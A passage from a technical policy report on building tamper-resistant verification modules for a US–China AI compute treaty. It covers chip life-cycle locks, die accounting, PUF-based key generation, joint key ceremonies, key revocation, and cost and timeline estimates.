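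OpenTitan's *Device Life Cycle* describes locks that depend on the chip's state. The chip records that state in write-once memory, so nobody can return it to an earlier one. A new die does nothing until the tester enters a password, which is the same for every chip. This opens the test circuits, the debugging port and a direct route into the permanent memory, but the hardware still prevents anyone from loading the chip's most important secrets. The plant can lock the chip again before sending it to the next test site. After the last test, another password puts the chip into its production state, which closes all three.

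The same password can instead put the chip into a development state, in which it can receive an identity while its debugging port stays open. A dishonest tester could do this to a few chips. They would work normally, but someone at the data centre could later connect a debugger and interfere with the software that produces the reports.

Inspectors could catch this by reading the state of every finished chip. The check is straightforward with Caliptra, an open root of trust for larger chips, because its life-cycle controller remains accessible in every state, according to CHIPS Alliance's *Caliptra Subsystem Provisioning Guide*. A rigged substitute could report any state its maker chose, so the readout is useful only if inspectors already know the chip is genuine.

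Manufacturers also like to be able to reopen chips that customers return as faulty. In OpenTitan, the company that created the chip can do this with a password unique to it. The hardware first erases the owner's stored data, and the chip can no longer produce its old keys. Caliptra lets the holders of certain signing keys reopen a production chip for debugging, with up to eight levels of access.

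Both designs also have a final production state in which debugging is unavailable, and a treaty chip should leave the factory in that state. But engineers could then not use the test circuits to find out why a chip had failed. If a failed chip led to an accusation of cheating, the two countries would have less evidence to settle it.

### Accounting for every die

Inspectors can use the wafer maps to check that no dies have gone missing. Suppose a run of 100 wafers produces 110,000 dies. If 6,000 fail the probe test, 1,000 break during assembly, 1,000 fail the final test, inspectors take 2,000 as samples and spares, and 100,000 go into service, every die is accounted for. If the total is 109,999, someone may have kept a genuine die.

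Rejected dies need the same joint seals and supervised crushing as rejected wafers. Inspectors should also be able to retest them, because the plant uses its own tester to determine which dies fail.

Counting the dies cannot detect a swap, because exchanging one die for another leaves the total unchanged. The log should therefore record each die's wafer, position and public key, and inspectors should repeat the identity check after packaging.

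X-rays can reveal an added die, which the identity check misses. The wires in a plain package are typically about 25 microns thick, so an ordinary industrial X-ray machine shows them clearly. A second die needs its own connections, which would not match the wiring diagram. At one minute per chip, one machine running day and night could image 100,000 chips in about ten weeks. But the image is too coarse to show the circuits on the die, so it would not expose a substitute with the same outline and pads. Inspectors therefore need both checks.

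The dies could also stay unpackaged until technicians build the verification modules. Inspectors from both states would escort the wafers from the foundry, then watch a machine mount the bare dies on their boards. If the dies are mounted face down, their backs stay exposed, and inspectors can photograph them with Huang's infrared method before anyone closes the enclosure. But bare dies are fragile, and the work needs a clean room. Mounting machines can also place thousands of dies an hour, too many for a person to follow, so the inspectors would still depend on cameras and counts.

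A wafer-level package is a practical compromise. The plant adds solder balls to the whole wafer before cutting it, so each die can go straight onto a board without a frame, wires or moulded plastic. This removes several steps at which someone could interfere and leaves very little room for a second die. However, the package gives the silicon less protection, so the module's enclosure has to provide more.

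The independent, randomly chosen test sites that Aarne and Petrie propose might find faults or open locks that the maker had ignored, but staff at those sites would also have deep access to the chips. If a Chinese foundry made the wafers and a US plant packaged and tested them, the United States would have less reason to fear forged reports, but China would have more reason to fear an added die that stole data. Both states would still need observers at the plant.

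Custody logs can connect these checks. The engineer Katsioulas explains in Semiconductor Engineering's *Infusing Trust Into The Supply Chain* that a chain of custody requires a linked certificate at each handover, from wafer to die to package to board, because passing on the chip's number alone is not enough. IPC, an electronics industry association, has a similar scheme in which each shipped part comes with a signed record of its factory, production line and date.

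These systems make it hard to alter the recorded history later, but an authorised employee can still sign a false entry. The certificate for a tray of chips also cannot prove that the tray still holds the same chips. To confirm that, inspectors would have to seal the tray, check the seal on arrival and challenge the chips again. If they challenge every chip, they need not reject the whole shipment over a broken seal, but they should repeat the X-rays in case someone has repackaged a chip.

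### One die or several

Advanced packages can hold several dies, often side by side on a silicon interposer that wires them together. Designers could make a guarantee processor hard to bypass by putting it in such a package beside the AI accelerator, but the package would be much harder to inspect.

Any second die in a plain package is suspicious, but an advanced package is supposed to contain several, so inspectors would have to establish that each one was genuine. Vashistha, Rahman and colleagues point out in *ToSHI* that a company combining dies from different suppliers usually cannot see the dies' layouts or test patterns. They found no independent body that could vouch for the dies, and wrote that packaging research had concentrated on reliability and barely addressed security. A treaty could give inspectors the verification chip's layouts, but accelerator makers would strongly resist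 disclosing theirs.

An attacker could also tamper with the interposer. Tiny solder bumps connect it to the dies and block part of an X-ray image. A saboteur could narrow a power wire beneath one of these bumps so that the wire overheated and failed. Simulations suggest that such a change could pass electrical tests, stay hidden from X-rays and disable the wire after about a day of use. Inspectors would be more likely to find it if they examined the interposer before the dies were attached.

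Zeng reports that advanced packaging also remains scarce because of demand for AI chips, so verification modules that needed it would compete for it with the accelerators they were meant to monitor. A separate chip in a plain package avoids this competition. If a module pairs a US chip with a Chinese one, each should have its own package, so that each state can X-ray and challenge the other's chip before technicians put both on the board.

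## Creating keys that no factory ever holds

Even if both states watched a verification chip go through the foundry and the packaging plant and found nothing wrong, someone with a copy of its signing key could still deceive them. The Prover could use a copy to forge reports that it is complying, and the Verifier could use one to fabricate evidence of cheating to show other governments. Inspecting the chip would not expose either forgery, so the states have to make sure that nobody gets a copy of the key.

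### The SIM-card keys

SIM cards show the risk of key injection, in which a company generates keys outside the chip and loads them in. A SIM card and the mobile operator's network share a secret key, so the company that prepares the card has to send the operator a copy.

The Intercept (2015) reported, based on documents from the NSA whistleblower Edward Snowden, that British and American intelligence had broken into the network of Gemalto, a Dutch company that made about 2 billion SIM cards a year. Britain's signals intelligence agency, GCHQ, also searched the email of people at card makers and phone operators for files of keys being sent to operators. Some companies sent these files with weak encryption or none. In a two-week trial in 2010, GCHQ obtained 85,000 keys by searching six email addresses. Anyone with the keys could decrypt calls intercepted over the air, including old recordings,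 without leaving a trace on the operator's network.

Six days after the report, Gemalto (2015) replied that the operation "probably happened". It had detected two sophisticated attacks in 2010, but said they had reached only its office networks, where it kept no keys, and could not have led to a massive theft. Gemalto also pointed out that it had never sold cards to the Somali operator that lost a reported 300,000 keys, and that only 2 per cent of the key exchanges listed in one document came from card suppliers. According to Android Central's *Gemalto denies 'massive theft' of SIM card encryption keys*, security researchers who spoke to The Intercept found Gemalto's reply far too optimistic.

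A six-day investigation could hardly rule out a theft that might have happened five years earlier. But the two accounts agree that the agencies obtained keys mainly by intercepting copies in transit, and that this method failed against Pakistani operators. Gemalto says it was using its secure transfer system with those operators at the time. Better encryption would similarly protect a treaty's keys from outsiders, but not from the company that generated them.

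### Making the key inside the chip

A verification chip can generate its own secret key, a random number *x*, and calculate the public key *xG* from it, as the smart-card chips did in Mavroudis and colleagues' system. Only *xG* has to leave the chip, because others can use it to check signatures but cannot work out *x* from it.

The random number comes from a circuit that measures electrical noise. Flashbots suggests wiring the key's memory so that only this circuit can write to it. Inspectors could look for that restriction in the netlist and then in the layout. The chip would also have to block every way of reading the key out, including through its test circuits.

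Flashbots recommends creating the key late, when inspectors verify the chip or the operator receives it, so that fewer people handle the chip while it holds a secret. But inspectors need a key before packaging so they can later confirm that the packaging plant has not swapped the die. The chip could therefore create two keys. It would create an identity key during the first wafer test and use it only to prove that it is the same die. After the final test, it would create a second key for signing reports, and sign the new public key with the identity key to link the two.

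The chip needs to keep its signing key when the power is off. Many designs burn the key into fuses. But blown fuses are fairly large, and Bellemare (2024) warns in *Research Directions for Verifiable Crypto-Physically Secure TEEs* that an attacker can read them by imaging the chip.

Bellemare also distinguishes a curious manufacturer, which builds the chip as designed but would read the key if it could, from a malicious one, which changes the design. Generating the key on the chip protects well against a curious manufacturer, but a malicious one could weaken the random-number circuit or add a hidden way to read the key, so the states would still have to inspect the silicon.

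### Deriving a key from the silicon

A physically unclonable function (PUF) lets the chip recreate its key each time it starts, so the key need not be stored in fuses. The most common kind uses SRAM, the chip's fast working memory. Each SRAM cell contains two inverters that each feed the other's input, so the cell settles at either 0 or 1 when the chip starts. Tiny differences between the transistors make most cells settle at the same value every time. The pattern across a few thousand cells differs from chip to chip, and the factory cannot choose it.

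Some cells are almost evenly balanced, and their values change from one start-up to the next. A key with even one wrong bit is useless, so the chip has to correct these errors. During a one-time set-up called enrolment, it records public helper data that lets it later recover the original pattern. The table shows a common method using five cells. "Compare" means writing 1 where two rows differ and 0 where they match.

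| Step | Bits |
|---|---|
| Cells at enrolment | 1 0 1 1 0 |
| Random choice between five 0s and five 1s | 1 1 1 1 1 |
| Compare the two rows to get the public helper data | 0 1 0 0 1 |
| Cells at a later start, with the third one wrong | 1 0 0 1 0 |
| Compare these cells with the helper data | 1 1 0 1 1 |
| Replace every bit with the majority value | 1 1 1 1 1 |
| Compare with the helper data again to recover the original cells | 1 0 1 1 0 |

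This is a five-fold repetition code, and it fails only if at least three of the five cells are wrong. If each cell has a 10 per cent chance of error, the probability of failure is

10(0.1)³(0.9)² + 5(0.1)⁴(0.9) + (0.1)⁵ = 0.00856,

or about 0.9 per cent. That is still too high, because a string of 128 bits would come out entirely correct only one time in three.

A second code corrects the remaining errors. One standard code spreads 64 bits of information over a block of 127 bits and can correct up to ten errors in the block. After the repetition code, a block contains about one error on average, and the chance of more than ten is about one in 60 million. Three blocks would use 1,905 cells and fail about once in 20 million starts. The chip would then hash the recovered pattern into a shorter secret and derive its signing key from that secret.

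In *Efficient Helper Data Key Extractor on FPGAs*, Bösch, Guajardo and colleagues aimed to fail to recover the key at most once in a million attempts, with 15 per cent of the cells wrong. To meet this target, a repetition code alone needed 33 cells per bit, or 5,643 in all. A five-fold repetition code combined with a larger second code needed 2,260.

Kietzmann, Schmidt and Wählisch (2023), in *PUF for the Commons*, cite tests in which the error rate rose from 6 to 10 per cent at extreme temperatures. At 15 per cent, the three-block example would fail about once in 540 starts. Delvaux, Gu and colleagues (2015), in *Helper Data Algorithms for PUF-Based Key Generation*, warn that an average error rate can mislead because some chips are noisier than others. Treaty engineers would have to design for the noisiest chips. A chip that cannot recreate its key cannot send a report, and the Verifier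 might suspect the Prover of causing the failure.

### What helper data reveals

The helper data in the table is 0 1 0 0 1, which leaves only two possibilities for the cells: 0 1 0 0 1 or 1 0 1 1 0. Five cells therefore provide at most one secret bit, and less if an attacker knows that one possibility is more likely. For example, if each cell has a 60 per cent chance of starting at 1 and the helper data is 0 0 0 0 0, the cells must be all 0s or all 1s, and an attacker who guesses all 1s will be right 88 per cent of the time.

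Real chips can have biases of this size. Kietzmann and colleagues read the memory of 708 identical circuit boards in a French research network. Across the boards, many memory positions started at 1 about 40 or 60 per cent of the time. Someone who had studied many boards could therefore guess some of another board's bits better than chance, and a factory would have the most chips to study. The team still concluded that the boards could supply keys with more than 128 bits of security, because designers can use extra cells to make up for what the attacker knows.

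Choosing only stable cells makes error correction easier. *SRAM-based Physically Unclonable Function using Lightweight Hamming-Code Fuzzy Extractor* (2025) selects cells so stable that a simple code correcting one error is enough. But Delvaux and colleagues found that selecting stable cells can increase their bias, so the list of chosen cells may also leak information.

An attacker may also learn about the key by changing the helper data and watching whether the chip still starts. The Prover would have years to try this. One defence is to burn a hash of the genuine helper data into the chip's fuses at enrolment. The chip could then reject any helper data that did not match the hash, which would not need to be secret.

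The greatest danger for a treaty comes before enrolment. The factory cannot choose the cells' starting pattern, but it could read the pattern through the test circuits and later combine it with the public helper data to recreate the key. The design would therefore have to prevent every test circuit from reading these cells, even in a new die, and inspectors would have to check that it did.

### Cloning attacks and product claims

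Researchers have cloned physically unclonable functions (PUFs). Helfmeier, Boit and colleagues (2013) used a focused ion beam to alter a chip so that its memory gave the same response as the original's. Oren, Sadeghi and Wachsmann (2013) described a cloning attack that uses the gradual loss of memory contents after the power goes off and does not require opening the chip. They tested it on two 65 nm designs. *Feasibly clonable functions* (2013) reported that standard laboratory equipment could recover the memory's whole pattern, and concluded that memory-based PUFs were only marginally more secure than ordinary key storage.

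Some other PUFs accept a huge number of inputs and produce an output for each, and a verifier can use these outputs to recognise the chip. Attackers have used machine learning to predict the outputs of many such designs from a sample. Bellemare thinks PUFs that only generate a key are safer, because they give attackers few inputs and outputs to learn from.

Companies that sell PUFs are much more confident. Synopsys, an American supplier of chip designs, says that hundreds of millions of devices use its memory-based PUF. The product holds an industry certificate for substantial protection against software and hardware attacks. In the Synopsys article *SRAM PUF*, Bijnens and van der Leest (2024) write that security laboratories attacked it with microscopes, lasers, ion beams and probes without finding a weakness, and that its average failure rate is below one in a trillion. Synopsys' *Industry's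 First Certified Automotive-Grade PUF* describes the keys as "nearly impossible to be cloned, extracted, or stolen".

Current products may withstand the attacks from 2013, because designers have had years to add defences. But the best evidence for those products comes from their seller, and ordinary certification does not test a chip against a hostile state that owns it for years. Flashbots favours combining a PUF with a random-number circuit. The chip could store a randomly generated key in encrypted form and use the PUF to decrypt it, so an attacker would need both the stored data and the cells' pattern.

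### A joint enrolment ceremony

The two states could create each signing key together, using the same mathematics that Mavroudis and colleagues used to divide a key among three chips. Here the chip and both states would each contribute a secret number, and the chip would add them up. Engineers from both countries would carry out the following steps after the final test:

1. They check the chip's identity, confirm that its test circuits are locked and put it in a shielded box, so that it cannot communicate with anything outside by radio.
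2. The chip chooses a secret number *x*, an American device chooses *a* and a Chinese device chooses *b*. Each calculates a public point, *X* = *xG*, *A* = *aG* or *B* = *bG*, and publishes a hash of it.
3. Once all three hashes are public, the chip and the devices reveal their points.
4. Each state's device sends its secret number to the chip over its own cable and then erases it.
5. The chip adds the numbers to get the signing key, *x* + *a* + *b*, and reveals the public key *Y*. Both states check that *Y* = *X* + *A* + *B* and ask the chip to sign a new random message.
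6. Both states sign a register entry that contains *Y*, the chip's serial number and its position on the original wafer.

If an American factory had weakened the random-number circuit, the United States might be able to guess *x*. It would also know *a*, but it could not forge a report without *b*. The same protection would apply if the factory were Chinese. The equation in step 5 also prevents the chip from replacing the agreed key with one its maker already knows.

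The protection depends on keeping *a* and *b* secret. If the states read out random numbers for the chip to add, anyone who could guess *x* would know the whole key. Security chips can already take in a secret after manufacture. Caliptra, for example, can mix in one called field entropy, so a key copied in the factory is not enough. Synopsys says its PUF can supply this secret, but it would be more useful to a treaty if the states supplied it.

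An altered random-number circuit could still expose the key later. In Mavroudis and colleagues' signature scheme, *s* = *r* − *ke*, where *k* is the secret key, *r* is the one-time number, and *s* and *e* are public. Anyone who can guess *r* can calculate the key from a single report, as *k* = (*r* − *s*)/*e*. The chip can avoid this by deriving *r* from a hash of its key and the message, so that it needs no random numbers after enrolment. But a Trojan that bypassed this step, or leaked *a* and *b* through the chip's power use, would also defeat the ceremony.

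The mathematics also cannot show that a real chip took part. A computer program could choose *x*, accept *a* and *b*, calculate the correct *Y* and sign the test message. A PUF would not help, since the program could invent a memory pattern.

Only physical checks can rule out a simulated chip. The shielded box prevents a package from relaying the questions to a computer outside, and the cables should run directly to the chip, not through the plant's tester. The identity key links the chip to a particular die, but only if inspectors confirmed that the die was real when they first recorded the key. Inspectors can X-ray the package to look for a second die. After enrolment, they should also select some chips to destroy, because a sample taken earlier would not include a fake brought in for the ceremony.

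A module that carries one chip from each state would depend less on the ceremony. Each state could enrol its own chip in private, as long as a valid report needed signatures from both chips, because then neither state could forge a report alone.

### Withdrawing a key

The register has to change when a chip fails, goes missing or shows signs of tampering. Flashbots points out that users of commercial security chips must trust the operator of such a register not to issue false certificates. Two rival states could each keep a full copy and accept only changes that both had signed. They could also publish the register so that other governments could check a disputed report.

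Requiring both states' signatures to withdraw a key would be risky, however, because a Prover that had stolen the key could refuse to sign. If either state could withdraw keys alone, the Verifier could make the Prover's data centres appear to break the rules. A reasonable compromise would let either state suspend a key immediately but require both to withdraw it permanently. Baker and colleagues similarly suggest requiring several parties to approve any enforcement action. Suspension would not count as a violation or shut down any accelerators, and the Prover would have a fixed time to install a spare. The treaty would also have to limit how many keys a state could suspend at once.

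Withdrawing a key also raises doubts about old reports, because a thief can put any date on a forged report and the signature will still be valid. Each state should therefore record when it receives each report, and the two states should regularly exchange hashes of their records. If an investigation later found that someone had stolen a key in June, the reports that both states had recorded in May would remain credible.

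If a chip's random key were stolen, the chip could go through enrolment again, provided its memory allowed a new key. New helper data can give a PUF a different key, but anyone who knows the pattern of its cells can work out that key too, so inspectors would have to replace the chip.

### Who signs the updates

Anyone who can change a chip's software may not need to steal its key, because new software could make the chip sign false reports. The chip should therefore accept an update only if both states have signed it. Before signing, each state would build the program from the same source code and check that it got an identical file. The chip should also keep a counter that only goes up, so that the Prover cannot reinstall an old version with a known flaw.

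Requiring both states' signatures lets either state block a repair. This would be especially dangerous under the flexHEG rule that stops accelerators which miss a regular update, because a state could shut down its rival's data centres just by refusing to sign. The current software should instead stay valid until both states approve a replacement. If the Prover blocked the repair of a serious flaw, the Verifier could stop relying on the affected chips and demand other evidence, such as an inspection. Giving a third country the deciding signature would break the deadlock, but would also let that country and one rival install software that the other rival had rejected.

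The chip can limit the damage from a bad update by keeping its enrolled key away from the software that writes reports. A small program, permanently fixed in memory at manufacture, would control that key. Each time the chip started, this program would hash the reporting software and create a temporary key for it. The program would then use the enrolled key to sign a certificate containing the hash and the temporary public key, so the Verifier could see which software had produced each report. If both states approved a flawed update, they could reject reports from that version and keep the chip in service.

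## How many modules are needed, what they cost and how long they take

Two states could hold a joint key ceremony for a few thousand chips without much trouble. They would need dozens of stations working around the clock for a year to do the same for ten million. Which arrangement is practical therefore depends partly on how many AI accelerators there are and where in the data centre the modules go.

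### Counting the accelerators

The research organisation Epoch AI estimates chip sales from company accounts, disclosures and media reports. According to its *What you need to know about AI chips*, the five largest designers had shipped roughly 20 million accelerators by the fourth quarter of 2025, about half of them Nvidia's. The total does not account for retired chips, and in most of the ranges in its *AI Chip Sales*, the upper end is about twice the lower.

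Epoch AI's quarterly figures add up to about 7.7 million accelerators for January to September 2025. That is too high, because its *Changelog* records a correction in March 2026 that cut the total for Amazon's Trainium2 chip from about 2.5 million to 1.4 million. Allowing for the correction, the total is about 7.1 million, a rate of 9.5 million a year.

The total computing power of the accelerators sold each quarter grows about 2.5-fold a year, according to Epoch AI's *AI chips*, but much of that growth comes from faster chips. Broadcom shipped about 800,000 of Google's TPU accelerators in the third quarter of 2026, barely more than the 780,000 Epoch estimated for the same quarter of 2025, but with about 2.5 times the combined computing power. Faster accelerators don't need more modules, so ten million a year is a reasonable planning figure for 2026 too.

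| Where the modules go | Shipped by late 2025 | Estimate for end of 2026 | Added each year |
|---|---|---|---|
| One per accelerator | 20 million | 30 million | 10 million |
| One per eight-accelerator server | 2.5 million | 3.75 million | 1.25 million |
| One per data-centre link | 20,000 | 30,000 | 10,000 |

The last row assumes one 100-gigabit link for every 1,000 accelerators, so a cluster of 100,000 would have 100 taps. The real number could easily be several times higher or lower. The server row is also approximate, because some newer Nvidia systems put four accelerators in a tray instead of eight.

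Most of the modules would go to the United States. Epoch AI estimates that 72 per cent of the AI computing power sold since 2022 has ended up there and about 10 per cent in China. If the modules followed the same pattern, the United States would receive about seven for every one that China received. Under random assignment, a bad chip meant to spy on the United States would therefore end up there about seven times in eight, while one meant for China would end up in China about one time in eight. China's share of the modules would be somewhat larger than its share of computing power, because its own accelerators are slower, but random assignment would still protect China better than the United States.

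### Ten million chips on 10,700 wafers

The number of chips of area *A* that fit on a round wafer of diameter *d* is approximately

π*d*²/(4*A*) − π*d*/√(2*A*).

The first term divides the wafer's area by the chip's, and the second allows for incomplete chips at the edge. A 200 mm wafer therefore holds 1,257 − 89, or about 1,170, chips of 25 mm² each. If 80 per cent of them work, each wafer yields about 930 usable chips, and ten million modules need roughly 10,700 wafers.

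SkyWater's plant in Austin can start that many wafers in about ten days, Hua Hong in 19 hours and SMIC in eight hours. A larger guarantee processor would not take much longer to make. If it measured 100 mm² at 28 nm, a 300 mm wafer would yield about 510 good chips, and ten million chips would need about 19,500 wafers. The plant that TSMC's joint venture is building in Dresden should eventually make that many wafers in half a month.

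Making ten million modules a year would take about 900 wafers a month, enough to keep a dedicated line busy. The states could therefore justify a small permanent line with resident inspectors instead of borrowing one for a single run.

### What a module costs

The table shows the cost of a batch of modules for a first agreement and of a year's supply for the whole industry. Figures based on assumptions are rough planning numbers, not suppliers' quotations.

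| Item | 100,000 modules | 10 million modules | Basis |
|---|---|---|---|
| Design and verification | $50 million | $50 million | Assumption, with teams from both states |
| Masks | $1.1 million | $1.1 million | Northwest AI Hub's price at 28 nm; older nodes cost less |
| Wafers | $0.2 million | $16 million | Assumption of $1,500 a wafer |
| Packaging and test | $0.2 million | $20 million | Assumption of $2 a chip |
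| Board, enclosure and assembly | $20 million | $2,000 million | Assumption of $200 a module |
| Resident inspectors | $15 million | $60 million | US spending under the INF Treaty, doubled for two teams, for three months or a year |
| Imaging 1 chip in 1,000 | $3 million | $310 million | Puschner's imaging speed, assuming $50 an hour |
| Total | $90 million | $2,460 million | |
| Cost per module | $900 | $250 | |

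The wafers account for less than 1 per cent of the larger total and the enclosures for about 80 per cent. Most of this report's arrangements concern the silicon, but the budget depends mainly on the enclosure, which nobody yet makes in quantity. In the larger batch, a module would cost just under $100 if the board and enclosure cost $50, and about $1,050 if they cost $1,000.

At Epoch AI's prices, the $250 module would add 0.6 per cent to the price of Nvidia's B300 ($43,000), 2 per cent to that of Google's TPU v7 (about $12,000) and 6 per cent to that of Amazon's Trainium2 ($4,000). All three are below the 10 per cent that Cankaya expects governments and companies to tolerate, but only the B300 meets the preferred limit of 1 per cent. The TPU percentage is slightly overstated, because Epoch's price is what Google pays its suppliers, not what an outside customer would pay.

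For the whole industry, $2.5 billion is about 1 per cent of a year's spending on AI chips. TechInsights' *Narrative* (2026) forecast a $220 billion market for AI processors and accelerator cards in 2025.

One module per server would be much cheaper. On the same assumptions, 1.25 million modules would cost about $325 each, or $40 per accelerator. But a server-level module could monitor only what enters and leaves the server, and a larger enclosure might cost far more than $200.

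### Making inspection affordable

Inspecting one chip in a thousand, the rate Aarne and Petrie suggest, would destroy 10,000 of ten million chips. The chips are cheap, but photographing them is expensive. Puschner's group took about 25 hours to photograph each square millimetre, and its test chips measured only 1 to 2 mm². At that rate, a whole 25 mm² chip would take 625 hours, or 26 days. At $50 an hour for the microscope and staff, photographing would cost about $31,000 a chip, or $310 million for the sample.

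Finishing in a year would take about 780 microscopes. At $500,000 each, they would cost $390 million, so the hourly rate is realistic only if the laboratories use them for several years.

The states could save most of this money by inspecting a fixed number of chips from each batch instead of a fixed fraction, because the chance of finding a bad chip depends on how common bad chips are and hardly at all on the size of the batch.

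| Chips imaged out of 10 million | Bad chips needed for a 95% chance of detection | Cost of imaging |
|---|---|---|
| 300 | 100,000 | $9 million |
| 3,000 | 10,000 | $94 million |
| 10,000 | 3,000 | $310 million |

A state that wanted to hide a large training run would probably have to corrupt tens of thousands of modules, so a sample of 3,000 is enough to deter it. Sampling 10,000 would cost over $200 million more and would still almost certainly miss a single chip planted to steal a model.

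Inspectors could also photograph less of each chip. Memory takes up most of the area of many security chips, including almost nine-tenths of the German module, and its regular pattern is easier to check by other means. If a 25 mm² chip had 3 mm² of logic outside the memory, imaging that part would take 75 hours. A sample of 3,000 chips would then cost about $11 million and occupy 28 microscopes for a year. Inspectors should also image a few randomly chosen patches of memory, because otherwise the factory would know where to hide a change.

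A finer node shortens the checking, because the time depends on the circuit's area. The same circuit takes up a quarter as much silicon at 65 nm as at 130 nm, which is another reason to prefer 65 or 40 nm when inspectors use electron microscopes.

Some checks have to cover every chip. The next table gives the equipment needed to process ten million chips in a year if each machine runs for 8,000 hours.

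| Check | Time per chip | Machines or stations |
|---|---|---|
| X-ray of the package | 1 minute | 21 |
| Joint key ceremony | 2 minutes (assumption) | 42 |
| Infrared image of the circuit | 5 minutes | 104 |

None of these numbers is prohibitive. The ceremony needs the most people because each station must have at least one person from each state on every shift. Filling one post around the clock takes four people, so 42 stations would employ at least 336.

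### Adding a second chip or using an FPGA

A module that pairs an American chip with a Chinese one needs two designs, two mask sets and two inspections, but only one enclosure. On the figures above, the second chip adds about $40 to a $250 module, or about $10 if inspectors use the cheaper sampling plan. Aarne and Petrie supposed a much larger increase, a doubling from 5 to 10 per cent of the accelerator's price. If each bloc insisted on its own enclosure, one inside the other, the cost would come much closer to doubling.

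A fixed chip that costs $98 less than an FPGA recovers the cost of its masks after about 11,000 copies, and the cost of its masks plus $50 million of design and verification after about 520,000. The break-even point is between the two, because the states would have to write and check the code for an FPGA too. A fair guess is a few hundred thousand modules.

Even for ten million modules, choosing FPGAs would add only about $90 to the cost of each module, which buyers of $43,000 accelerators could afford. The more serious objection is that the factory would know exactly who had placed an order that large, so the states would lose the anonymity of buying from distributors' stock.

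### From design to installation

The stages below are rough estimates for a project that starts from nothing and finishes each stage before the next begins.

| Stage | FPGA tap | Separate module with a new chip |
|---|---|---|
| Design | 3 to 9 months | 6 to 12 months |
| Trial run | 1 to 3 months | 6 to 8 months |
| Security review | 3 to 6 months | 6 to 12 months |
| Volume production | 1 to 3 months | 4 to 8 months |
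| Installation at the first large sites | 1 to 3 months | 6 to 12 months |
| Total | 9 months to 2 years | 2.3 to 4.3 years |

The first three stages for a new chip take 18 to 32 months. Scher and Thiergart are at the optimistic end of that range. They think engineers could design and test one version of flexHEG in less than two years and then retrofit it to existing accelerators.

Building the circuit into the accelerator takes longest. *Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute* cites an estimate by Aarne and colleagues that development would take 18 months to four years and that the chips would take another four years to spread widely enough. A project that began now would finish between 2032 and 2034. Designing a leading AI chip takes a year or longer, according to IAPS's *How AI Chips Are Made*. Nvidia has already started shipping its next generation, Rubin, according to Epoch AI, so a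 new circuit would have to wait for a later generation.

The circuit would take four years to spread because old accelerators stay useful for about that long. Epoch AI found a median of 3.9 years between the release of a leading AI chip and the last frontier model trained on it. Once the circuit is in production, it costs very little. *Embedded Off-Switches for AI Compute* calculates that 10,000 security blocks would occupy about 0.5 per cent of an Nvidia H100. But the states would have to trust the factory that makes the accelerator, which for nearly all leading chips belongs to TSMC.

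Installation could take longer than manufacture. If fitting a module and its enclosure takes half an hour, 100 technicians would need about 12 weeks to equip a cluster of 100,000 accelerators. Retrofitting 20 million accelerators would take 5,000 technicians a year. Many of those accelerators would be close to leaving frontier work by the time the modules were ready, so it makes more sense to fit modules to new accelerators and use taps for the older ones.

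The states could save the most time by designing and reviewing the module before they have a treaty. They could adapt an existing open design, such as OpenTitan or Caliptra, and order the wafers before the security review ends. If the review then found a flaw, they would have to throw away $16 million worth of wafers, but saving several months is worth that risk.

Shortening the review would be a poor way to save time. Aarne and Petrie note that commercial chip developers typically compromise on security testing in their hurry to stay ahead of competitors. In the meantime, the states could rely on inspectors in the data centres. Scher and Thiergart argue that physical access can often substitute for technology that is not ready. An early start is feasible because ownership is concentrated. According to Epoch AI, five American companies held about 71 per cent of the world's AI computing power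 at the end of 2025.

### The best choice at each scale

For a first agreement, FPGA-based taps are a better choice than a new chip on cost and time. If a tap with its enclosure costs $10,000, 30,000 of them would cost $300 million, or $10 for each accelerator they cover. A thousand taps at Anthropic and Amazon's New Carlisle data centre would cost $10 million, while Epoch AI puts the site's capital cost at $35 billion. At those prices, the states could afford to put several rival devices on every link. A new chip would save almost no money at this scale and take at least a year longer.

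If a rule requires a module on every accelerator, a fixed chip at 65 or 40 nm, made on a small dedicated line that both states supervise all year, looks like the best choice on these figures. Pairing it with a chip from the rival's foundry would add so little cost that price should not decide whether to do it. The states would do better to spend their early research money on the enclosure, which costs more than the rest of the module and has to protect both chips.
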